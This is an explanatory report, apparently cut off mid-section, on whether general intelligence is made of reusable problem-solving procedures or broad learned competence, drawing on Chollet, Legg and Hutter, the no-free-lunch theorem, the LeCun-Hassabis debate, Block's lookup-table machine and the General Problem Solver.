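# Whether general intelligence consists of reusable cognitive procedures or broad learned capability

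## What is in dispute

General intelligence is the ability to solve many kinds of problems, including kinds that are new to the solver. An adult can follow a recipe, check a bill and learn a new card game in one afternoon. Some AI systems now write programs, prove theorems and translate between languages. Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers mostly agree that this breadth exists, but they disagree about what produces it.

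According to the procedure view, general intelligence is a set of processes that people or machines reuse to solve problems in many domains, such as chess, algebra and cooking. The usual candidates are breaking a goal into subgoals, searching among options and checking a result. If this is right, a chess player who takes up cooking already has the most important processes and mainly needs to learn new facts. According to the competence view, general intelligence is a large body of learned skill and knowledge covering many domains. On this view, a chess player who also cooks has learned two separate skills, and someone who seems good at everything has learned a great many.

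The disagreement has a long history. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) traced two pictures of the mind through psychology and computing. In one, which he associates with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the mind is a collection of special-purpose programs. In the other, which runs from Aristotle and Locke to Alan Turing, the mind is close to a blank slate with a general ability to learn. Chollet thinks both are probably wrong. Neither picture exactly matches the procedure view or the competence view, because both pictures also include claims about what people are born with.

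Arguments about general intelligence tend to conflate three questions: whether the same components are used in different domains; whether those components are inborn, designed or learned; and whether intelligence is the skill one has or the speed at which one gains it. The example of a long addition problem is enough to show that these questions are separate.

### Three ways to add two ten-digit numbers

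Take 4,738,205,916 + 2,691,847,305. The answer is 7,430,053,221, and there is more than one way to get it.

One way to add two ten-digit numbers is to look up the sum in a table. Counting those with leading zeros, there are $10^{10}$ ten-digit numbers, so a table of every pair has $10^{10} \times 10^{10} = 10^{20}$ entries. The computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009), in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, imagined a person who cannot add, sitting in a room with a book that lists the sum of every possible set of twenty ten-digit numbers. The person looks up the answer for each set passed into the room. The book would need $10^{200}$ entries, more than any physical universe like ours could hold. Levesque thought the smaller table, for two numbers, was at about the limit of what engineers could then build.

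One could instead narrow down the answer with partial rules of thumb. For example, a number ending in 16 plus a number ending in 05 gives a number ending in 21, and a number between 4.7 and 4.8 billion plus a number between 2.6 and 2.7 billion gives a number between 7.3 and 7.5 billion. No single rule gives the sum, but enough overlapping rules leave only one candidate. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that several language models do arithmetic with such a "bag of heuristics".

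Or one could carry, as children learn to do at school. Start at the right, add the two digits in the column and any carry from the column before, write down the last digit of the result, and pass on a 1 if the result was ten or more. In symbols, if $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the digits in column $i$ and $c_i$ is the incoming carry (with $c_1 = 0$), then

$$s_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i + b_i + c_i \ge 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

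In the example, 6 + 5 makes 11, so you write 1 and carry 1. Then 1 + 0 + 1 makes 2, 9 + 3 makes 12, and so on. Levesque's second book gives a version of this procedure for adding twenty numbers, and he compares the book to a pamphlet. Its first page is itself a lookup table of the 100 sums of two single digits, so even the clearest procedure here depends on a little stored knowledge.

If two ten-digit numbers to be added each gain an eleventh digit, the big table has no entry for the new pair, and extending it by one digit per number would make it a hundred times larger. The rules of thumb about last digits still hold, but those about size only cover numbers up to ten billion, so the result is likely to end correctly but have the wrong magnitude. The carrying procedure still works and needs only one more column, with no new knowledge.

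This makes the longer number a good test, though a less decisive one than it looks. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that a learner who has mastered 16-digit sums should manage a million digits, and that one who makes occasional mistakes has completely failed to understand addition. By that standard, many people who can carry digits do not understand addition either, because they make mistakes and run out of memory. Chollet gives multiplying ten-digit numbers as an example of a problem too large for human working memory. A model may also have every digit rule it needs and still fail because the numbers appear in a different layout. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) points this out about a very small language model that trained on every two-digit addition and failed on three-digit ones.

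Real learners may fit none of the three descriptions. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports on models that wrote out their additions. Accuracy generally fell as the numbers grew longer. But the models did best, at 96.8 to 100%, when a carry ran through every column, and worst, at 65.6 to 73.8%, when the digits made a long carry look likely but did not produce one. Someone who just followed the carrying procedure would have no reason to find the second kind of sum harder.

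### Whether the same parts do the work

Carrying works for all whole numbers, but only in arithmetic, and the procedure view requires procedures that also work outside a single subject. When a pupil carries, she splits a large sum into columns, does them in order and keeps an interim result in mind. A cook who plans a dinner for twelve also splits the task, orders the pieces and keeps track of what is already in the oven. The procedure view is right about these two activities if the same process runs in both, and the competence view is right if they are alike only when described abstractly.

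A shared description therefore proves little without evidence that something in the head or the machine is literally the same. One possible source of evidence is transfer, the effect of training in one task on performance in another. Near transfer is improvement on tasks closely related to the trained one. For example, practice with ten-digit sums helps with twelve-digit sums, or with subtraction. Far transfer is improvement on tasks only loosely related to the trained one, as when practice with sums makes someone better at planning dinners. The line between near and far is a matter of judgement, and researchers draw it in different places.

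Some psychologists doubt that intelligence is general. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, says that general intelligence does not exist in machines or in nature. She argues that different problems need different abilities and that these can conflict, as in young children, who plan badly for the same reason that they learn quickly and flexibly. Her argument counts against a single all-purpose ability, but less so against a modest procedure view, on which several processes each serve many domains and none serves all of them.

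### Where the parts come from

The same procedure can be designed or learned. An engineer designs a pocket calculator to carry digits in addition, while a person learns to do it at school. Broader procedures, such as working through subgoals, can also have either origin. In this report, a procedure is domain-general if it is used in many domains, whatever its origin.

Inborn parts can be narrow. Chollet lists reflexes such as a newborn's grasp among the things people start with, along with broader abilities such as a sense of small numbers and of two-dimensional space.

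A third option combines the two views. A learned procedure that serves many domains is both a reused process, as the procedure view requires, and part of a body of learned skill, as the competence view requires. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) provides a small example. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, were trained to add numbers with the digits in reverse order, and they failed on numbers longer than those they had practised. When they also trained on longer examples of related tasks, such as adding digits while ignoring the carries or only marking where a carry occurs, they could add longer numbers too, often up to the length used in the related task. This suggests that the networks learned parts of a procedure in one task and reused them in the other, although success rates alone cannot confirm this.

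Learning can also turn a procedure into stored facts. Children usually learn to add single digits by counting up, and they take longer to answer when the digits are larger. Thomas Lund notes, in work on models of single-digit arithmetic, that adults' answer times look more like recall from memory. An adult who adds longer numbers by carrying therefore uses a procedure whose smallest steps were once procedures themselves and are now stored facts.

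One general learning process might also build a separate skill for each domain and then play no part when the skill is used, a possibility the two labels obscure. Such a mind would reuse its parts almost entirely while learning. Someone who tested only its finished skills would mistake it for a pure case of the competence view.

### Skill, or the speed of gaining it

For Chollet, two pupils who add equally well can differ in intelligence at addition if one learned to carry from ten worked examples and the other from ten thousand. He defines the intelligence of a system as its efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, given what it started with, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differ from that experience. His formal version separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" that it produces. During training, the system receives situations and feedback and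 revises the program. During evaluation, the finished program handles new situations without the system. The program's score measures skill, but judging the system's intelligence also requires knowing how much starting knowledge and experience went into producing the program.

His reason is that developers can give a program skill by supplying enough examples. Given unlimited examples, a program that stores past situations and copies the response from the most similar one can master any video game, but it will be useless in the next game. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow had earlier expressed a similar idea, describing intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) applies his phrase to AI.

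Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) take the opposite side in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, arguing that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson's account of the essay for the University of California, they look for breadth across domains and strong performance within them, and treat speed and efficiency as inessential. In a passage that a reader quotes under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say that a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good as one who needed a single year. This is true of chess skill, but Chollet disputes that it is true of intelligence, so the example cannot settle the matter.

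In the same discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough lookup table could pass any typed test without being intelligent. One reply, based on Levesque's arithmetic, is that no such table can exist, so good performance on an unrestricted test is evidence of something better than a table. Maudlin answers that size is irrelevant, since the table shows that behaviour and intelligence differ. These points can both be right, because behaviour may be good evidence of how a system works even if it doesn't define intelligence.

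*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that performance definitions can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while definitions based on learning efficiency can end up measuring only aptitude for one class of puzzle. Neither kind of definition decides between the procedure view and the competence view. Learning speed, for example, does not show whether a system has a procedure, because a slow learner may end up with the carrying procedure, and a computer can copy a table in seconds.

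Psychologists make a related distinction, which goes back to Raymond Cattell. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallized intelligence is the ability that rests on acquired knowledge and skill. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) describes a similar division between abilities that reflect knowledge and abilities that reflect processing power. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) applies the fluid-crystallized distinction to machines, treating general knowledge as crystallized and reasoning in novel tasks as fluid. This distinction does not match the one between the procedure view and the competence view. Carrying in arithmetic, for example, is a procedure, but it is crystallized because people learn it at school. Chollet says much the same of reading and writing, which he calls multi-purpose skills.

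### How a language model learns

Language models matter to this dispute because they can perform many kinds of tasks, and because researchers can retrain them, alter them and examine their internal computations. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. The network is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

A language model's first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Software cuts a vast collection of text into short fragments and feeds them to the network, which assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The software then checks which fragment actually came next and adjusts the network's weights slightly to make that fragment more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. To predict what follows "17 + 25 =", a network could store the answer, combine rules of thumb or compute the sum. Pretraining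 rewards accurate prediction, however the network achieves it.

Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a person or a program scores them, and the software adjusts the weights so that the successful attempts become more likely. Long sums are easy to score because a calculator can check the result. If writing out the columns leads to more correct answers, the model will learn to do so more often. It might have learned a new procedure, or it might be making more reliable use of one it picked up from textbooks during pretraining.

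A trained model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt, the text that a user gives it. Researchers call this in-context learning. If the prompt contains "4 § 3 = 8", "10 § 5 = 16" and then "2 § 6 =", a capable model can continue with 9, having in effect worked out that § means "add, then add one more". Its weights do not change, so it does not retain the rule once the prompt is gone. This complicates judgments about how quickly a model learns, because the answer depends on whether one counts only the two examples in the prompt or also the vast amount of text used in pretraining.

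### What each view predicts

The two views share more predictions than their supporters tend to admit. Both predict positive correlations between mental tests, which psychologists summarise with a statistical factor called *g*. This factor need not reflect a shared process. Chollet points out that running, swimming and throwing scores would also correlate, although physical fitness comes from many interdependent factors. Both views also predict near transfer, since related tasks share facts as well as procedures. Evidence from damaging a system or inspecting its parts needs similar care, because any task with written questions requires a way to read them, and a fault there will lower every score.

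The table presents each view in a fairly pure form. Its last column marks the predictions both views share, so these cannot be evidence for one over the other.

| Evidence | If the procedure view is right | If the competence view is right | Shared by both views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations | Scores in different domains still correlate among people or models with equal knowledge and practice | The correlations shrink towards zero once knowledge and practice are equal | Scores on most tests correlate positively |
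| Training | Practice of a shared procedure in one domain brings far transfer | Gains stay close to the trained material, and each new domain needs its own training | Practice improves the trained task and brings some near transfer |
| Altered problems | Performance holds up when the surface changes and the same procedure still applies | Performance falls as problems move away from what the solver has learned | Longer problems cause more errors, because there are more steps to get wrong |
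| Damage | Some limited injuries, or deletions from a network, impair reasoning in many domains at once | Limited damage impairs some domains and spares others | Damage to reading, attention or output lowers scores everywhere |
| Inspection | The same brain regions or network circuits do the central work in different domains | Largely different regions or circuits do the central work in different domains | Tasks share some machinery for taking in questions and giving answers |

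## Theoretical arguments about whether one method can serve many problems

Researchers disagree about whether the procedure view could be true even in principle. Some argue from mathematics that no single method can work well on every kind of problem. Others think the world is orderly enough for one general method to work, or even that any mind able to cope with the world must have one.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

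The best-known argument against an all-purpose method is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996 and extended with William Macready in 1997. Roughly, averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well, so none does better than guessing.

An example with three inputs shows why. Suppose a function assigns yes or no to each of the inputs A, B and C. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such functions. A learner sees the answers for A and B and must guess the answer for C. The table compares a learner that repeats the answer for B, one that gives the opposite of the answer for B, and one that always guesses yes.

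| Answers for A, B, C | Repeats B | Opposite of B | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | right | wrong | right |
| yes, yes, no | wrong | right | wrong |
| yes, no, yes | wrong | right | right |
| yes, no, no | right | wrong | wrong |
| no, yes, yes | right | wrong | right |
| no, yes, no | wrong | right | wrong |
| no, no, yes | wrong | right | right |
| no, no, no | right | wrong | wrong |

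Each learner is right about four functions out of eight, the same as tossing a coin. A cleverer learner would do no better, because exactly two functions fit any pair of answers for A and B, and those two disagree about C. The same is true of larger problems. If the learner has seen $m$ of $n$ inputs, $2^{n-m}$ functions still fit, and half of these give yes for any particular unseen input.

One can dispute the premise that all eight functions count equally, though nobody disputes the mathematics. If the three answers tend to agree, yes-yes-yes and no-no-no might each occur a quarter of the time, and each of the other six functions a twelfth of the time. The learner who repeats the answer for B would then be right two-thirds of the time (1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4 = 2/3), and the learner who gives the opposite answer would be right one-third of the time.

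Goldblum and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems share regularities, so the theorem may not limit machine learning in practice. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data. A very short program can print a million yeses, but a list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Nearly all possible sequences are like the coin tosses. There are fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one in a thousand sequences of $n$ bits can shrink by more than ten bits. The theorem therefore averages almost entirely over noise, which no one could learn. For orderly problems, Goldblum and colleagues think a preference for simple answers is enough, and they argue that neural networks are well suited to such problems.

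This reply rebuts the claim that a broadly useful method is impossible, but it doesn't show that one method is enough, because problems can have different kinds of structure. A commenter under *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes two landscapes in which the task is to find the highest ground. One is a broad hill covered in random bumps, where the best strategy is to model the hill and ignore the bumps. The other is an almost flat plain with a hundred tall, narrow spikes. The plain has plenty of structure to exploit, but one has to find each spike and deal with it separately. The procedure view fits a world whose problems resemble the hill, while the competence view fits one whose problems resemble the spikes.

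### Whether people are general

In December 2025, two AI researchers argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human generality is an illusion. He said, for example, that people play chess badly compared with computers because they don't have the memory to search through enough sequences of moves.

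Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he described brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which in theory could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

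A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and some Turing machines can run any program. This is not enough to support Hassabis's argument, because running a program is different from finding one. A patient person with enough paper could follow the instructions of any program. To learn a task, however, the person has to discover the instructions, often from a few examples. The no-free-lunch theorem applies again here, so the person succeeds only if the task has regularities that suit their way of learning.

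LeCun and three colleagues make his side of the argument at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They distinguish two reasons for calling people general. One is that an average educated adult can do many things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can train for almost any job, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They object that both reasons define generality by what people do and then treat people as the model of it. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, and no amount of training would bring a person to the level of a chess program.

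Goldfeder and colleagues also answer Hassabis. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but they say that even if this is true, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A rule that sorts cases by forty yes-or-no features has to cover $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations. Most such rules have no description much shorter than 1.1 trillion bits, so no person could learn one. This supports their claim, but these are the same patternless problems that make the no-free-lunch theorem true, and hardly anyone needs to solve them. The argument shows that people are not universal learners, but it doesn't establish whether they use the same procedures on all the problems they can solve.

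The chess example has a similar gap, because a person may be weak at chess and still use a general procedure to play it. LeCun explains the weakness by saying that people have too little memory to search far ahead. Limited memory would also make it hard to plan a long proof or a large dinner, and a shared limit across all three tasks would fit the procedure view fairly well.

The paper also argues that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost nothing, so a specialist will beat it. This assumes that every task needs its own share of energy. Carrying in addition is a counterexample, because one short procedure handles endlessly many sums. However, those sums are endlessly many tasks only if each sum counts as a task, rather than addition as a whole, and the energy argument gives no way to choose between the two.

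Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, but add that it can do harm when the tasks compete for the same capacity. They also say that some large models send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. They do not expect a machine that also folds laundry to match AlphaFold, a system built to predict the shapes of proteins. That may well be right, but it concerns which system does best at a single task. A generalist could use shared procedures throughout and still lose to a specialist in every domain.

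The paper's distinction between doing tasks and learning to do them may be more useful. It sorts definitions of artificial general intelligence by whether a system must perform tasks from the start or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything, anything important, anything people can do, or anything important that people can do. The paper favors definitions based on learning. It proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to adapt to useful tasks they can't do. It suggests measuring this by how fast a system picks up new skills.

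LeCun made the same argument in 2026 when, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he cited a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget that defines intelligence as "what you do when you don't know". LeCun can consistently say that people are specialists and that intelligence lies in adapting to new problems, as long as a broad learning process produces the narrow skills. The paper calls the brain "a system of systems" and predicts that fast adaptation will need a variety of models, so it does not assume that this process is a single mechanism.

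### Two formulas for intelligence

Two well-known mathematical definitions fall on opposite sides of this distinction. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) define intelligence by success: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, the system under test, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward lies between 0 and 1. $V_\mu^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits long has a weight of $2^{-10}$, or about a thousandth, and one that needs twenty bits has a weight of about a millionth.

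Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition as infeasible, since no finite system could do well in every computable environment. That objection would be fair if the definition were an engineering target, but as a measure it gives every agent a score and requires none to reach the maximum. The formula also weights environments unequally, so the no-free-lunch theorem, which treats all functions equally, does not make all agents score the same. A worse problem is that no program can compute $K$ for every environment. The values also depend on the choice of programming language. Goldfeder and colleagues note that Legg and Hutter saw practical obstacles to turning the definition into a test.

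Chollet's definition, by contrast, is about the efficiency of learning. With the notation slightly simplified, his formula is

$$I = \underset{T}{\text{average}}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{G_{T,C}}{P_T + X_{T,C}}\,\right].$$

$T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill the system must reach on it, and $\omega_T$ is how much one values the task. $C$ is a possible course of training that gets the system to that level, and $p_C$ is its probability. In the fraction at the end, which matters most, $G$ is how far the final problems go beyond what the training prepares the system for, $P$ is how much of the solution the system had at the start, and $X$ is how much relevant information it received during training. A system scores well if it turns a little knowledge and experience into skill at problems that differ from its training.

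By Chollet's formula, one system can be ten times as intelligent as another that reaches the same skill on the same tasks. Suppose $G = 0.5$ and $P = 0.1$ for both. If one learns quickly and needs experience of $X = 0.4$, its fraction is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1. If the other learns slowly and needs $X = 4.9$, its fraction is 0.5/(0.1 + 4.9) = 0.1.

Legg and Hutter's formula can reverse the order. Suppose there are three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The slow learner has already finished its training and collects a reward of 0.9 in each, while the quick learner starts untrained and collects 0.6 because it has to learn as it goes. The slow learner scores 0.7875 and the quick learner 0.525. Learning slowly during the test does lower an agent's score, because it loses reward while it is still working out what to do. But the formula doesn't measure how long an agent trained before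 the test, so a system that already knows a great deal can score well however slowly it learned.

Chollet's formula penalizes a system for starting out with a general procedure, such as working through subgoals. The procedure is part of the solution to many tasks, so it raises $P$ for all of them and lowers the score, as a store of ready-made facts would. The penalty is reasonable because without it a developer could raise the score by building in answers. (Chollet's ARC puzzles, which grew out of this definition, try to limit the knowledge a solver needs to a small, shared set.) But someone who thinks intelligence consists of general procedures may not want to lower a system's score for having them.

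### One general capacity or many narrow ones

Neither formula describes how the system works internally. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* addresses that question. It calls general intelligence compact if there are efficient methods for solving real-world problems in general that are not assembled from many narrow methods. The alternative is an ensemble, in which general intelligence consists of narrow problem-solvers and something that selects, creates and combines them.

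A method can have a short description without being compact in this sense. The essay's example is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every computable environment and gives more weight to the simpler ones. A few lines of mathematics define AIXI, and it would do extremely well by Legg and Hutter's formula, but those lines describe an enormous mixture of separate predictors. AIXI also could not run on any real computer.

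The essay, which its author describes as exploratory and unconfident, leans towards the ensemble. The case rests partly on specialised brain regions and partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that the less structure the world's problems share, the more a capable mind will have to rely on narrow methods. People are the best available example of general intelligence, and the author thinks they look like ensembles. But the author notes that evolution builds on what is already there, so it may have started with an ensemble and had no path to a compact design, even if that would work better. The make-up of human minds is therefore weak evidence about what is possible.

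A commenter argues that the essay needs three options. A mind could apply a single process to everything, create special-purpose processes as it needs them, or have a fixed set of special-purpose processes and little ability to go beyond them. The author replies that "ensemble" mostly meant the second option, and admits to never having considered the third as a model of general intelligence. This narrows the dispute a good deal, because creating a new process for any task is itself a procedure that serves many domains. The author also writes in the essay that people probably have some general machinery for abstraction, planning and learning.

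The remaining disagreement is about transfer. If people apply one process to everything, improving it should make them better in every domain at once. If they create narrow processes, improving the part that creates them should help them learn the next domain faster but do little for the skills they already have. The commenter adds, however, that even a mind with a single process would have to learn particular arrangements of chess pieces, which would help little in Go. Both accounts are therefore compatible with good chess players being ordinary at Go.

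Thane Ruthenis, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argues for a general capacity that a system either has or lacks. This capacity lets a system devise good rules of thumb for an unfamiliar environment without much trial and error. Ruthenis says Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth, who all write about the risks of advanced AI, hold similar views, but warns that they may not accept this framing.

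Ruthenis starts from the fact that the world is much bigger than any mind in it, so a mind has to think in summaries, such as a market instead of each trader or a strategy instead of each chess move. The things in these summaries follow their own rules, just as a ball behaves differently from the particles that make it up. A mind cannot know in advance what the next set of rules will be, so Ruthenis concludes that it has to be able to model anything. He says people can do this, and can use pen and paper when their memory runs out.

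The last step is too strong. If you don't know which of many situations you will meet, you need a wide range of abilities, but not an unlimited one. A cat, for example, survives in a world full of chemistry and economics without being able to model either. The argument does support the claim that a mind facing constant novelty benefits from being able to form new concepts, but people who favour an ensemble can accept that.

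Ruthenis supports the either-or claim by comparing intelligence to Turing-completeness, the ability of a system to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A system is either Turing-complete or not, and those that are can imitate all the others. A commenter objects that the bar for Turing-completeness is very low. Even Rule 110, a row of cells that switch on or off according to their own state and that of their two neighbours, is Turing-complete. If intelligence has a similar threshold, simple neural networks from the 1990s may already have passed it. The Rule 110 example also weakens Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines, because a property that Rule 110 shares with the brain can't be what makes the brain intelligent.

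A reply under *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* clarifies that general intelligence is a planning method that requires Turing-completeness, not Turing-completeness itself, and argues that the method is all-or-nothing because the requirement is. This doesn't follow, just as cars range from very slow to very fast even though a car needs an engine to drive and either has one or doesn't. An all-or-nothing requirement separates systems that can plan this way from those that can't, but those that can may still differ widely in how many domains they handle well.

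The same commenter notes that logic, planning, strategic games, language and art all once seemed to need a core of general intelligence, and that engineers then found ways to build each without one. Ruthenis, asked what the world would look like without such a core, answers that people would find other minds incomprehensible. An octopus might take a series of actions that clearly helped it, and no one could work out why. Ruthenis argues that since people can always explain what animals do, they must have a fully general capacity to understand. But these explanations come from many scientists working for years with instruments and borrowed ideas, so they are better evidence about science than about any single capacity in an individual mind.

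Ruthenis also considers how a language model could handle new material if it lacks this capacity. If a prompt sets a nonsense word equal to −1 and then asks for 3 plus that word, the model answers 2. On his account, it has a stored routine for arithmetic with slots for a variable's name and value, and larger routines for solving equations or doing mathematics have slots for smaller ones. The model would be adapting, but only in ways that training had already prepared. He suspects that this is a very inefficient way to reach full general intelligence, but he concedes that enough routines with enough slots would eventually amount to it, which makes a supposedly all-or-nothing difference look more like a matter of degree.

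The commenter traces the disagreement back to older posts by the economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky about the future of AI in 2008. Hanson thought that a mind's power comes mainly from its content, a large number of separate pieces of knowledge and skill that must be acquired one by one. Yudkowsky gave more weight to architecture, the overall design that lets a mind gather and use content. This dispute is close to the one between the competence view and the procedure view, but it differs because Hanson could be right that content matters more even if that content consists largely of reusable procedures.

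Another argument for a general capacity is that people learn too efficiently to be trying things at random. Suppose a new task involves thirty yes-or-no choices and only one combination works. There are $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, combinations, and trying them all at one per second would take 34 years. People master tasks with far more choices, so they almost certainly rule out most options without trying them. But they may do this using knowledge of similar tasks or thinking skills they learned from others, in which case the efficiency comes from learned competence.

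### A machine that answers from a table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that takes this kind of knowledge to the extreme. Its builders write down every possible conversation of up to, say, an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It does no reasoning, yet it can discuss cooking, chess or algebra as well as its builders could. Block, like Maudlin, concluded that behaviour alone does not make a system intelligent.

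The two formulas score Block's machine very differently. In environments consisting of a typed conversation, it would collect as much reward as its builders could have, and Legg and Hutter's formula would count that success in full. In Chollet's full definition, $G$ depends on what the system knew at the start, so a machine with every answer stored scores zero because it has nothing left to generalise. Anyone who is sure that the machine is not intelligent therefore has a reason to reject breadth of success as a definition of intelligence.

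The machine is also a pure case of competence without reuse. Its entry for "What is 17 + 25?" is separate from its entry for "What is 25 + 17?", and the builders have to write both. Like Levesque's book of $10^{200}$ sums, its table would be too big to exist. With 26 letters and a space, there are $27^{100}$, or about $10^{143}$, strings of a hundred characters. Most are gibberish, but if even one in $10^{100}$ were a sensible question, there would be $10^{43}$ questions to store. A language model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each holds $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits. If it can answer a fair share of those questions, it must use the same weights for a vast number of them.

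So some reuse is certain, even without an experiment, in any system of realistic size that answers this many questions. The extent of that reuse is less clear. The same trillion weights take up two terabytes, enough for a separate two-gigabyte set of skills in each of a thousand domains. Each set could have its own way of splitting up problems and checking results, without sharing it with the others. The weights could equally well hold one set of procedures that serves all thousand domains, with facts filling the remaining space. Both arrangements fit the available memory and are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem, so argument alone cannot establish which one a system uses.

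## Computer programs built from general problem-solving methods

Researchers can test whether a procedure is general by writing it as a program and running it on several kinds of problem. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon started doing this in 1957 with the General Problem Solver, or GPS. Later programs also learned from practice, and some predict how much training in one task will help people in another.

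### The General Problem Solver

*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes a version of GPS whose core contains nothing about any particular subject. The core deals only with objects (such as the state of a puzzle), operators (actions that turn one object into another) and differences between objects. A separate "task environment" supplies the details of a subject. The core used about 4,700 words of computer memory. The task environment for symbolic logic used another 2,100, and the one for missionaries and cannibals, a puzzle about getting six people across a river in a small boat, used 900.

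GPS uses a method called means-ends analysis, which sets goals of three types, each of which can lead to the others. To transform one object into another, GPS compares the two and picks the most important difference. To reduce that difference, it looks for a relevant operator. To apply the operator, it checks whether the present situation meets the operator's conditions, and if not, the mismatch becomes a new difference to reduce.

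The psychologist Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, explains the method with the Tower of Hanoi. In the three-disc puzzle, the discs start on peg A with the largest, disc 3, at the bottom and the smallest, disc 1, on top. The solver has to get them all to peg C, moving one disc at a time and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Means-ends analysis goes as follows:

1. The biggest difference is that disc 3 is on A and belongs on C. Disc 2 is in the way, so the solver sets a subgoal of moving disc 2 to B.
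2. Disc 1 is on top of disc 2, so the solver sets a further subgoal of moving disc 1 to C, where it won't block B. Nothing prevents this, so disc 1 goes to C and then disc 2 goes to B.
3. The solver returns to disc 3. Disc 1 is now in the way on C, so it goes to B, on top of disc 2. Disc 3 then goes to C.
4. The biggest remaining difference is that disc 2 is on B. Disc 1 is on top of it, so disc 1 goes to A and disc 2 goes to C.
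5. Only disc 1 is still out of place, and it goes from A to C.

This takes seven moves, the fewest possible. A simpler method, hill climbing, always picks a move that makes the situation look more like the goal. If similarity is measured by the number of discs on C, hill climbing soon gets stuck, because disc 1 has to come off C before disc 3 can go there. Means-ends analysis moves disc 1 off C because doing so serves a subgoal.

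The same method also works outside puzzles. Anderson repeats an example from Newell and Simon in which a father wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between his current situation and his goal is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but its staff don't know that he needs one, so he has to telephone.

However, the Tower of Hanoi solution depends on knowing to rank large discs above small ones. A solver with the opposite ranking would put disc 1 on C, then have to remove it to get disc 2 there, and remove both to make room for disc 3. In GPS, the programmer supplied the ranking of differences for each subject and a table showing which operators affect which differences. GPS therefore shows that one procedure can work in several domains, but its success depended partly on knowledge specific to each domain. The memory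 figures don't show how much it depended on that knowledge, since a short ranking can save an enormous amount of search.

### From programs to people

A program that solves a problem proves that its mechanism is sufficient to solve it. The citation for Newell and Simon's Turing Award, printed with their lecture (Newell and Simon, 1976), credits them with demonstrations of this kind. But other mechanisms may also be sufficient, just as there are several ways to add two numbers.

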